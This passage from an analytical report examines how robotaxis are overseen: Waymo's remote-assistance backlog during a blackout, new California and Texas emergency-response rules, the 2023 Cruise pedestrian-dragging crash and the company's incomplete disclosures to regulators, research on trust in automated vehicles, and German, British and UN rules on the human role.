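In the queue example, 108 assistants, 38 more than were on duty, could just keep up with requests during the blackout. If all 2,500 cars requested help every 3 minutes, Waymo would need 278. Most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that the company can increase assistance as demand changes, but a backlog can form faster than people can get to their desks. Extra assistants also can't help a car that has lost its connection, as happened in Wuhan.

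A handful of people assigned only to the hotline could probably have answered its 31 calls that afternoon and evening. They would also have needed a way to get cars moved, since answering quickly is of little use if they then have to wait in the same queue as the cars.

Waymo mainly chose the second remedy, letting its cars decide more for themselves. It updated the software across its fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued that the cars could have avoided the traffic jams if Waymo had let them drive without the extra check.

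This could work without removing every check. With the numbers above, 70 assistants can keep up if each car in the blackout sends a request every 5.2 minutes instead of every 3, or a little over 40% fewer requests. When a car would almost always have made the right decision anyway, a confirmation prevents few errors and leaves the car waiting in a junction.

The risk is that some confirmations did prevent errors. On the night of the blackout, police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. Waymo's account leaves out how often an assistant told a car to wait at a dark signal, which would best show how much safety the checks provided. A mistake in the new software would also affect the whole fleet, whereas an assistant's mistake affects one car.

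On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, and in May it paused its service in six cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Driving into floodwater can endanger passengers, which is worse than blocking the road by stopping unnecessarily, so it makes sense to give cars more freedom to proceed at dark signals than at water of unknown depth.

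The third remedy is to take the fleet off the road early. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble. That would have limited the number of cars on the road, but cars returning to their depots would still have had to cross dark junctions. One video from that evening shows Waymos stuck outside a depot. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. Suspending service also takes transport away from people who may need it, although in this case city officials were asking residents to stay at home.

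A company such as Waymo could decide in advance what would trigger a pause, such as a certain number of cars waiting for more than a minute. It would then not have to debate the question during the emergency, and the city could know what to expect. Greater autonomy would also make early withdrawal easier, because cars that can cross a few dark junctions unaided can get out of the way sooner.

### Giving orders to a car with no driver

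Firefighters can direct a human driver on the spot with eye contact, gestures and conversation. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation by the City and County of San Francisco, argued that these methods were much faster than the substitutes available for driverless cars. At the March hearing, Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the city's fire department, said that firefighters can phone Waymo and ask remote staff to move a car. Sometimes nobody answers or the staff can't move it, he said, so the firefighters have to move it themselves.

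California has since turned some of these requests into legal duties. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, partly to implement AB 1777, a 2024 law. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

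The department's own announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, sets out the main powers. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* and Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* give further details:

| What officials need to do | What the rules require | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
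| Reach a person | Companies must respond to calls from first responders, and vehicles must have a two-way communication link | 30 seconds |
| Move a car by hand | Companies must give first responders access to a manual override and explain how to remove the car from the road | Yearly update of the plan |
| Keep cars out of an area | Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic "do not enter" order | 2 minutes |
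| Record a violation | Police can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which it must report to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if there was danger to others |

The notice fills a gap in enforcement. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, once stopped a driverless car that had made an illegal U-turn during a drink-driving operation, but they issued no citation because there was no driver to receive it. A notice now goes to the company, and the DMV can see whether the violation recurs. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit for violating the emergency-zone rules, a much heavier penalty for a fleet operator than a traffic fine.

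Sources differ on what the two-minute limit requires. The law firm Covington (2026) writes that a manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area, and Land Line describes the duty similarly. FreightWaves writes that the vehicles must be out of the zone by then. A company can send an instruction in two minutes, but a car in gridlock may be unable to leave. An order covering a third of a city would be even harder to follow, because every departing car might have to cross several intersections without working traffic lights.

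At the March hearing, Waymo wouldn't commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. The new rules give emergency officials a way to clear an area without the company's agreement. The rules are more useful for a single fire, where a small zone can keep new cars away, than for a city-wide power cut.

The 30-second rule is easier to check, and it directly addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't ensure that the car is moved once the call is answered. A later California law, Senate Bill 1246, addresses moving the car, though much less strictly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) says that most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

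The law will let local governments fine a company whose vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The fines can reach $10,000, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Companies will have to provide "local incident technicians" who can help at the scene, tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure, and report how quickly they respond to incidents.

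Half an hour is a long time to block a fire engine. The car that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes would have exceeded that limit, but one that held up a fire crew for 20 minutes would not. The technicians may matter more than the fine, because a person standing beside the car can talk to a firefighter and doesn't depend on an assistant being available. But blackout traffic would slow the technicians down too.

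Since 28 May 2026, Texas Senate Bill 2807 has required companies to obtain authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before they run automated vehicles commercially. To qualify, a vehicle must obey traffic law, carry a recording device and insurance, and be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies will also need emergency response plans.

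The conditions on FOX 7 Austin's list don't set a deadline for answering a firefighter's call. They require that a vehicle be able to stop safely, but many of the cars in San Francisco stopped without hitting anyone and still caused trouble because of where they stopped. The day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. The recording device would help investigators establish what a car did in such a case, but it wouldn't help the ambulance crew, who need the car to move.

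### July fireworks and November floods

Three days after California's emergency rules took effect, dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic as crowds left the Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures, and said it had worked with the city's emergency operations centre to clear its cars.

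SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that one disabled Waymo caused a line of other robotaxis to stop behind it instead of driving around. Human drivers gradually realised that the cars weren't going to move and overtook them. Waiting behind a stopped car is usually sensible, but if every car in the line does so, none of them gets past. More assistants might have helped here, though they could do nothing for a car with a flat battery.

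Four days later, the federal regulator NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". It asked them to prioritise fixing the problem and warned that it could take enforcement action.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had watched the forecast, reduced its fleet and stayed in contact with emergency agencies, but it didn't pause service until about 11 a.m. By the mayor's count, at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one passenger whose car stopped at a flooded junction. Remote staff tried for half an hour before they got it into the right-hand lane.

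Five cars were stranded, far fewer than on the night of the blackout, which suggests that reducing the fleet helped, although a flood doesn't affect every junction in a district the way a power cut does. Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo acted even earlier. It talked to the mayor for several days and paused its service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

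This is the early withdrawal that Koopman had wanted, and it is the best sign that Waymo and the city had learned to work together. But it depended on a forecast. Substation fires and earthquakes happen without warning, so in those cases a company can withdraw early only if it reacts to the first few stopped cars.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

In its strongest intervention of the year, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November 2026, for both passenger service and testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

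Two incidents came just before the order. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The officer had clear authority over every vehicle on that road, but had to risk a collision to exercise it because the car didn't respond to the patrol's signals.

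Waymo had already tried to fix the construction-zone problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after those corrections and despite an earlier restriction. Waymo replied that the recent encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant, but road workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so a regulator that acted only after a collision would be acting too late to prevent an injury.

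The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the failures, including evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Until then, Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, so the order is much narrower than the 2023 suspension of all driverless permits held by its rival Cruise.

The DMV acted within six days of the first November incident. That is quick for a regulator but too slow to help the officer on Interstate 280, who had seconds. The order also had an effect outside California, because Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Those employees have much the same job as the test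 driver in Tempe, but at higher speeds.

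## Cruise in 2023 and the conditions of public trust

California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways within days because it knew what the cars had done. It knew less about a much worse incident in October 2023. A driverless car run by Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise staff briefed the department the next day but didn't mention the dragging, which was the most important fact.

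Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to explain what the car did. It filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Its clients included GM as well as Cruise. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

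### The collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing Fifth Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. Exponent reconstructed the sequence:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
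| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with the woman underneath |

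The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. The car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, and people usually take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. But the software had earlier predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, and it did not account for the possibility that the collision might throw her into the car's lane.

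After the impact, a human driver would probably have done much better. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### Why the car drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car at once or pulled it over, depending partly on which side had been hit. It determined the side from where it had last tracked the object. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected almost nothing of the woman on the ground except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for the milder response of moving to the outermost lane and stopping there.

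The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot and drove on. Its failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this point, because after a collision it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it might be a person. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and didn't track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it could have driven up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop.

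The rule behind this manoeuvre made sense for most collisions, because after a minor scrape a minimal risk condition at the roadside is usually safer than one in a traffic lane. But if a person is under the car, pulling over drags them along the road. Suppose that dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 1,000. Software that has just lost track of whatever the car hit can't establish that the chance is that low, so the car should stay where it is.

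Cruise reached much the same conclusion. In November 2023 it recalled all 950 of its automated vehicles to install a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

### What the remote staff could have done

More than a week after the crash, a colleague interviewed Cruise's Arizona-based remote assistants. One recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't verify these accounts because one assistant declined an interview and the other didn't respond. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

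Cruise told the DMV on 16 October that remote staff were connected when the car moved off, but that the car made that decision by itself and staff gave no input until after the final stop. To prevent the dragging altogether, an assistant would have had to send a stop command within 1.83 seconds of the impact. Exponent estimates that a driver takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and a remote assistant also faces connection delay.

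A remote assistant who sent a stop command after three seconds might have shortened the dragging, since the car didn't begin its own emergency stop until 5.8 seconds. But this assumes the assistant could stop the car immediately and was already looking at the right camera. Remote staff were more useful afterwards, when they spoke to the emergency crew through the car and firefighters told them to keep it still.

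### What Cruise told its regulators

A contractor who reached the scene that night photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees attended a meeting about the crash at 6 a.m., and by 6:28 staff had a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

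Cruise then briefed one agency after another. Its staff planned to play the video and wait for questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself".

| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video cut out, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | That afternoon |
| California DMV | The two sides disagree about how much of the video played, but Cruise didn't mention the dragging | 13 October |
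| CPUC | A Cruise employee phoned but left out the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether he offered the video | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes | During the meeting |

The last meeting shows that the video could reveal the dragging if it played properly and people watched to the end. Some Cruise employees said that officials at the DMV meeting looked away in shock. Two employees recalled Wood mentioning a "minimal risk condition", but that phrase describes almost any safe stop, so nobody could learn from it that the car had dragged a person.

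Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were worse. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. Two lawyers who knew about it didn't add it. In a second report a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. It disclosed that the car had pulled the woman forward only in the third report, which it filed on 3 November after GM pressed for a fuller account. Cruise's press team also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, even hours after senior staff knew this was false.

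Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video while trying to hide the same facts from the DMV. That is a reasonable argument against a coordinated plan, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected the record later. Employees told the investigators that a colleague who had attended the DMV meeting was relieved that officials hadn't noticed the dragging. Staff may therefore have taken advantage of a misunderstanding without having planned a deception.

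California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), dated 24 October, suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving out the second movement. The department suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit the same day.

The DMV wrote that it had learned of the dragging only from another government agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. It asked Cruise for more footage on 10 October, so for up to a week it oversaw the fleet without knowing that the cars might drive off with someone underneath, even though it had the legal power to stop them at any time. A regulator that depends on a company for its facts can overlook a danger however strong its powers are. The same problem is central to the dispute over how often robotaxis request help.

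Simple changes could make a regulator less dependent on a company's judgement about what matters. Crash forms could require companies to state whether the vehicle moved after the first impact, in which case Cruise's paralegal would have had to find out. The regulator could also receive the complete recording automatically. When the DMV asked for footage from nine cameras, Cruise first showed it footage from six, leaving out the clearest views of the impact and the pullover.

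### The penalties and the end of the robotaxis

Cruise paused driverless driving everywhere in late October. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle but paid $112,500 in 2024. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission reflects worse on the company than Quinn Emanuel's findings from ten months earlier.

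The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash and its aftermath can't fully explain that decision, but they had set Cruise back a year while Waymo kept growing.

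### Trust that matches performance

Openness would probably have reduced the public's trust in Cruise in the short run, because the truth about the car was alarming. Cruise's head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories for that reason.

A better aim is calibrated trust, which matches how well a system performs. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, review research on how people come to trust automated vehicles too much or too little. The right level of trust depends on the situation as well as the vehicle. Someone might reasonably trust a robotaxi to stop at a red light but not to recognise a firefighter's hand signal.

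A good record can also mislead people about situations it doesn't cover. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before the crash without injuring a pedestrian. Even if their true average had been one such injury every 1.7 million miles, they would have had about a 5% chance of a clean record over that distance. The record also contained no evidence about what a car would do after running somebody over, because none of Cruise's cars had done so.

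Hiding the dragging also gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else Cruise had told them, including its good results, whereas the crash itself was evidence only about how Cruise's software handled one rare situation.

### Does more information raise trust?

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine sitting in the driver's seat of an automated car. They saw computer-generated pictures of two situations. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway, and in the other, their own car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school came into view. Half the drivers saw a simple display, and the rest saw a detailed one showing what the car had detected and what it planned to do. After each scene, all the drivers chose an action, from letting the car carry on to taking over, and rated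 their trust.

People who trusted the car more tended to give it more control (r = 0.58, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and those with negative attitudes to automated cars tended to trust it less (r = −0.58). People who trusted the car more in one situation tended to trust it more in the other (r = 0.58), but the amounts of control they gave it in the two situations were not linearly related (r = 0.00). Someone who was happy to look away on the motorway might well have grabbed the wheel near the school, and general questions about trust would not reveal that difference.

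The study reports that the amount of information influenced trust, but its preliminary results include only correlations and don't compare the two displays, so it can't show whether transparency raises trust. Its title comes from one of the 14 participants who added comments. Several others said they would trust the car as long as they could take over, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

Experiments suggest that the kind of information in an explanation matters more than the amount. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo and colleagues had people drive a simulator that sometimes braked automatically and gave a message about it. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the message more. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so a company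 that chose messages by customer satisfaction would have chosen the reason-only message, which was less safe.

In one experiment that Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe, people best understood explanations of why the car had not done something else. In another study in their review, people wanted explanations for near-crashes and emergencies much more than for ordinary driving, though an emergency leaves the least time to listen to an explanation.

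The clearest evidence that transparency can appropriately lower trust comes from Helldin and colleagues (2013), who tested 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. One group had a display of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive. These drivers trusted the car less than the others but took over faster when they had to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. A survey of trust alone would have made the display look like a failure.

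### What surveys of trust measure

Surveys of the general public usually find little trust in driverless cars. In early 2025 AAA, the American motoring organisation, reported that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten would be afraid to. The wording matters a great deal because respondents could take "a self-driving vehicle" to mean a Waymo in Phoenix, a Tesla supervised by its owner, or a car from a film. Most of them had never ridden in a driverless car.

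Comparing robotaxi riders with everyone else can mislead, because people who already trust robotaxis may be more likely to try them. Suppose that 300 of a city's 1,000 people trust robotaxis before the service opens. If 200 of those 300 try it, only 50 of the other 700 do, and nobody changes their mind, a survey would find that 80% of riders trust robotaxis, compared with 13% of people who have never ridden. Riding would seem to create trust, although it had no effect. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first trip, and preferably choose at random who gets a free ride.

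Even a well-designed survey records only what people say. People who say they would be afraid may still take a robotaxi at 2 a.m. when nothing else is available, and people who say they trust the technology may never use it. Surveys also don't measure safety, since most respondents can't know how often the cars crash. High trust in a dangerous fleet would be a reason for concern. The woman on Fifth Street never chose to rely on a Cruise car, so pedestrians' views need to be considered too.

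### When visible oversight creates too much trust

People seem to trust automated vehicles more if they believe they can take control or contact a human operator when necessary, and Tekkesinoglu and colleagues treat this belief as one of the main foundations of trust. The belief is sometimes justified. A passenger whose car has stopped in the wrong place is better off if someone answers the call button, and an injured pedestrian is better off if remote staff call an ambulance.

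Problems arise when people overestimate what a human overseer can do. A passenger who hears that "our team is monitoring your ride" may picture someone ready to brake, and a pedestrian may step out more boldly in front of a car that they think a person is watching. Cruise's staff were trained and connected to the car, but they had less than two seconds to stop it from moving off with a woman underneath. People can make the same mistake about an employee in the driver's seat, as the crash of Uber's test car in Tempe showed. Companies can show the public a staffed seat or call centre more easily than they can show response times and error rates.

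Experience can correct such expectations. In one study that Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite, drivers quickly adjusted their trust once a car clearly showed its limits. In another, drivers who had trained with an automated system reacted faster in emergencies and had better calibrated trust than those who hadn't. But robotaxi passengers get no training, and they shouldn't have to learn the limits of remote assistance from a collision. The company would have to tell them directly, for instance with a notice in the car saying that remote staff can answer questions, suggest a route and call for help, but cannot brake in time to prevent a crash.

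## How German, British, European and UN rules define the human role

Legislators can require a particular person to look after a driverless vehicle, as Germany did in 2021, or they can require a level of safety and hold a company responsible for meeting it, as Britain did in 2024. The United Nations and European Union rules for approving vehicles are closer to the British approach. All four sets of rules can be compared on who must be reachable, what that person may order, when the vehicle may reject an order, who is liable, and what the company must record or disclose.

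### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's law on autonomous driving has been in force since 28 July 2021, as part of the Road Traffic Act. It lets vehicles operate without a driver in areas the authorities have approved for them. Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren* explains that a natural person must still exercise "technical supervision". Section 1d of the Act defines the technical supervisor as someone who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it.

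The supervisor doesn't steer or have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle has to signal when it needs a decision and leave enough time to make one. The supervisor then assesses the manoeuvre or deactivates the vehicle. If the vehicle has entered a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the people inside immediately. This job is much closer to that of Waymo's remote assistants than to that of the test driver in Tempe. Luther describes the supervisor as someone who can intervene in an emergency. That is true when a vehicle is stranded, but the supervisor can't intervene in a collision two seconds away.

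A vehicle must deactivate when the supervisor or a passenger orders it to. It has to bring itself to a stop, and a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, recommended wording that would require it to stop in the safest place possible. But the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, even if the supervisor has ordered it.

The vehicle must also enter a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link to the supervisor. Its passengers may then need help when they can't reach anyone, as seems to have happened in Wuhan. Requiring a reachable human therefore adds another cause of stops, and a network failure could stop a whole fleet at once.

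The vehicle's keeper, which is usually the company running it, is liable for injuries even when it is not at fault. The supervisor can also be liable, and the Bundestag's research service (2026) lists the role as a new liable party. The keeper must make sure that somebody supervises the vehicle, and must insure that person. The keeper must also store data whenever a supervisor intervenes, including approvals of manoeuvres and commands sent to the vehicle. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these records, so it could work out how often human input changed a vehicle's plan, a figure Waymo would not give Senator Markey.

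These requirements suit a company much better than a family. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that a private person could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. In its bill, available in the Bundestag's records, the government assumed that citizens wouldn't own such vehicles in the foreseeable future, so it estimated no compliance costs for them.

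Under the detailed operating rules, the keeper must also fully inspect the vehicle every 90 days and test-drive it regularly. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls the fixed interval disproportionate because the vehicles constantly diagnose their own faults. Bitkom, a digital industry association, has an interest in lighter rules, and self-diagnosis can miss a fault in the diagnostic system itself. Still, a fixed interval makes little sense if one shuttle has driven 2,000 kilometres in that time and another 30,000.

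### A lorry in the lane

Suppose a driverless shuttle in a German city comes up behind a broken-down lorry that fills its lane. The only way past is across a solid line, which German traffic law forbids it to cross. Under the Road Traffic Act, the shuttle and its supervisor would deal with this as follows:

1. The shuttle recognises that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it stops behind the lorry in a minimal risk condition.
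2. It works out a path around the lorry and sends the supervisor a proposal, with data about the scene.
3. The supervisor checks whether the data show enough to judge the proposal and whether the manoeuvre would endanger road safety. If the view of oncoming traffic is poor, the supervisor should refuse, and the shuttle stays where it is.
4. If the supervisor approves, the shuttle checks the manoeuvre again and carries it out by itself. It still has to wait if a car is coming the other way.
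5. The keeper's records show that a supervisor approved the manoeuvre.

The German procedure gives the decision to somebody who can see the particular street, whereas in the earlier scoring example, whoever chose the weight on legality decided for every car in advance. The shuttle's passengers lose some time, and the procedure depends on enough supervisors being free.

As in Austin, the vehicle has little basis for rejecting a supervisor's wrong answer. If the supervisor mistakes a queue at a red light for a row of parked cars, the sensors will detect no danger in the empty lane beside it. The Act sets out how a supervisor approves such a manoeuvre but does not expressly exempt it from the solid line, so the supervisor needs a good reason for crossing the line.

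In Britain, an automated vehicle could legally pass the same lorry without a human decision, because drivers there may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Some of the need for human approval therefore comes from how strictly a country writes its traffic rules. If most approvals concern lorries like this one, legislators could reduce the supervisors' workload by adding such an exception to the traffic code.

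### A separate rule for remote driving

A technical supervisor would have no authority to steer the shuttle around the lorry. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung, which came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period. Under it, the person at the control station is legally the driver.

Separating the two jobs makes it clearer who is responsible for what. Tesla's remote staff in Austin do some of both, so a company doing the same in Germany would presumably have to satisfy both sets of rules.

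Even when the law is clear, connection delay can still cause conflict over responsibility, because a remote driver has all the responsibilities of a driver in the seat but less control over the vehicle.

### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, sets a test for the vehicle before it assigns any human role. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. A car that its owner has to supervise fails this test however well it drives. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking such a car drives itself, so repeating some of the statements about Tesla's Full Self-Driving in Britain would be risky.

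Every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. Some vehicles must also have a "user-in-charge", a person inside who could take control but isn't driving. While the system drives, section 47 gives this person immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle behaves, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and they lose the immunity if they don't take over within the time a takeover request allows.

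Under German law, by contrast, someone who activates a comparable Level 3 system and uses it to control the car still counts as its driver, according to the text of the Road Traffic Act in Haufe's *§§ 1*. That person may look away from the road and can avoid blame for a crash by showing that they were not at fault. But the British rule is clearer, because it doesn't hold people responsible for driving they aren't doing.

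The immunity protects drivers less if they take over just before a crash. If a driver responds in the eighth second of a ten-second takeover request and immediately hits a stopped car, he or she is driving again, and a court would have to decide what a competent person could have done in the time left. Regulators could avoid some of these cases by requiring longer warnings.

For vehicles with no user-in-charge, the Act relies on licensed operators. An operator has to detect and respond to problems during a journey, but the Act doesn't assign a person to each vehicle or set a number of staff per fleet. Secondary rules can add such details. Under the permit scheme for passenger services, the authorities consult emergency services before granting a permit, so firefighters can raise the questions that San Francisco's supervisors were still asking after the blackout.

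An injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the injured person doesn't have to prove which software failed.

### "Careful and competent", and the duty to be honest

Section 2 of the 2024 Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Suppose all drivers average 10 injury crashes per 10 million miles, while careful and competent ones average 6. An automated vehicle with 8 would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the standard.

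The figure of 6 is hard to establish because police records show who crashed but can't easily show how many miles careful people drove without crashing. Whoever defines the comparison group therefore strongly influences which vehicles pass.

The Act also makes it a crime to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it has required. The crime is more serious if the deception is linked to a death or serious injury. Both the company and the person it nominated as responsible for the information can be prosecuted, though a company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions. At Cruise, such a law would have given a nominated manager a strong personal reason to check the crash reports. The law's weakness is that a regulator must first discover that something is missing.

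Much of the British system still depends on secondary rules. In June 2025 the government announced that small passenger pilots without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026, and that it would implement the full Act, including its system of authorisation and licensing, in the second half of 2027. In late 2026, companies could therefore plan for the Act's main duties, but not yet for every detail of how they would have to prove a vehicle safe.

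### The UN regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says they aim to set common safety requirements and a shared way of testing whether vehicles meet them. The forum approved matching rules under two treaties because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 treaty, lets manufacturers sell a vehicle approved in one participating country in the others without further checks. A parallel text under a 1998 treaty covers countries such as the United States and Canada, which must first turn it into domestic rules.

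The United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft in a notice dated 30 July, after the June vote. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to stop the regulation. That seems unlikely, since the countries that voted in June did so unanimously.

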